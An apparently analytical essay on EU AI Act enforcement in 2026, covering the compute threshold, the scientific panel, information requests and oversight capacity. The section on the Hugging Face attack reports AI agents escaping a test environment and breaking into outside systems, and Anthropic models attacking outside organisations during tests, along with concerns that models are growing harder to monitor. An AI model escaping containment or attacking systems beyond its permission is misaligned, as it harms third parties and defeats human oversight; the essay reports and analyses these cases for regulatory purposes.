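| Information requests | The AI Office sent them in August and again in the autumn | Partly |
| Commission evaluations | The AI Office is preparing for them | No, they are too new |
| Fines | None for OpenAI or Anthropic | No, they are too new |

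### The threshold review

In February 2026, the Commission set out in an internal note which follow-up rules it would work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises the note, which MLex had seen. Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, came first. The review of the compute threshold was also a priority, but the criteria for systemic risk were among the "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this ruled out any work on them in 2026.

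Starting with procedures made sense, because a company could more easily challenge a fine if the Commission had no clear rules for imposing it. Putting aside the criteria, presumably those in Annex XIII, is harder to defend, since the Commission could clarify how much test results, autonomy or the number of users should count. A review of the threshold alone could become what McCray and colleagues called "changing without learning", because it can alter how many models the law covers without showing which of them are dangerous.

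In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The July amendments did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No decision on the threshold seems to have become public since then.

The main practical reason to raise the threshold is that the AI Office is small. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, or about two for each of the 38 people on the Office's safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her reasoning could support a higher threshold, though she wasn't calling for one. Raising it to 10^26 would also exclude models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which no longer match the most capable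 models.

But a higher threshold would also exempt newer models of the same size, and these keep getting better. Epoch estimates that open models are only months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, so some of them could soon do what worried regulators in 2026. A threshold of 10^26 might even miss a leading model that owes much of its ability to post-training. The best argument against raising the threshold, it seems to me, is that the Office can examine the most capable models first without exempting the others. That would deal with the staff shortage while preserving the information the Office gets about the rest.

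Delay also has a downside. If the Commission adopted a new figure in mid-December, the three-month period for objections would normally run until mid-March 2027. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply that about ten more models will exceed the threshold in each quarter of 2027. Keeping the figure at 10^25 may well be right, but if the Commission published that decision with its reasons, companies could plan and others could check the reasoning.

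### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel in June 2026. The extra duties had applied since August 2025, so for the first ten months the AI Office had no panel to warn it about a model.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. It then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The Commission doesn't define the last category in its account of the meeting, but it could include discrimination, which the Code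 of Practice moved off its main list.

The Commission's account doesn't mention a qualified alert, the formal warning that can lead to a designation. There may have been none, or the panel may have sent one in confidence. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Office already knew about them. Alerts should be most useful for models that nobody is watching, especially those below the compute threshold.

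### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer.

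Accounts also differ on what the Office asked and which companies it asked. The Swiss news agency AWP reports in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 AI companies, which it did not name. AWP describes the requests as covering both copyright and safety. Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests and links the figure of more than 30 only to the set on copyright and training data, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq's version is more plausible, because few companies develop the most advanced models. If it is right, most of the requests had little to do with systemic risk.

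The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The questions reduce legal uncertainty somewhat by indicating what the Office expects, though mainly for the companies that received them.

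The answers come from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on "providers' self-declarations". They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Office has taken a step in this direction by opening channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. An employee could tell the Office about a worrying test that the company left out of its report.

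### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 agents. The attack involved two of the four risks that the Code names, loss of control and cyber offence. The Code included loss of control largely as a precaution, which now looks justified.

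The attack also showed that tests used under the Act to learn about a danger can cause it. Testers who follow the Code try to bring out a model's full abilities, which is risky if the test environment isn't secure. Anthropic's models also attacked three outside organisations during tests.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, but doesn't specifically mention cyberattacks. The Code does mention serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and allows five days for a first report. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so under the Code its first report would have been due by 25 July. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet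 impose fines.

Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents. Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline doesn't seem to be public. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A company can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed, however clear its duty is. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

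The EU's public response was slow at first. In late July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had met the attack with "silence". By September, a Commission spokesman was urging providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

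On 6 November, almost four months after the attack, the Office sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. Bloomberg dates the questions about the breaches to October, but Virkkunen described the earlier requests as general ones about testing and monitoring. The open letter states as fact that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, while the Commission was still trying to establish whether the EU was affected.

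The Act may not apply to the attack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The difficulty is the Act's exception for research before a model goes on the market. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who suggested that the Commission could get around this exception by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

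The same people expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. In a formal decision, the Commission would have to explain how it reads the research exception, and a company could then ask the EU courts to review that reading. A ruling would reduce legal uncertainty even if the company won. The Commission also has to consider the political consequences, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

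### What the Commission can check for itself

According to etailment, the European Commission told reporters in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. In late November, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. They could have access to internal models, staff and incident records, so they might notice a poorly secured test before agents escaped from it. An evaluator who sees only the release version would probably miss such a test.

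The Office is still asking basic questions about the method, such as who is qualified, how much access evaluators need, and when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings. Published guidance is more developed on how companies should organise themselves. The European Commission's October document on Commitment 8 distinguishes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works.

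The Office may know much more than it has published, since it receives the companies' Model Reports. According to Uuk, in November it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Scientific uncertainty may therefore be lower inside the Office than outside it. The Office has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help an attacker.

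But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the classification rules are working. A provider may have persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, or tried and failed, without the public knowing.

Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 additional employees for its new enforcement work, on top of the Office's 145, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission was already facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. More staff would help the Office read reports and run tests, but they wouldn't settle whether the Act covers a model still in the laboratory.
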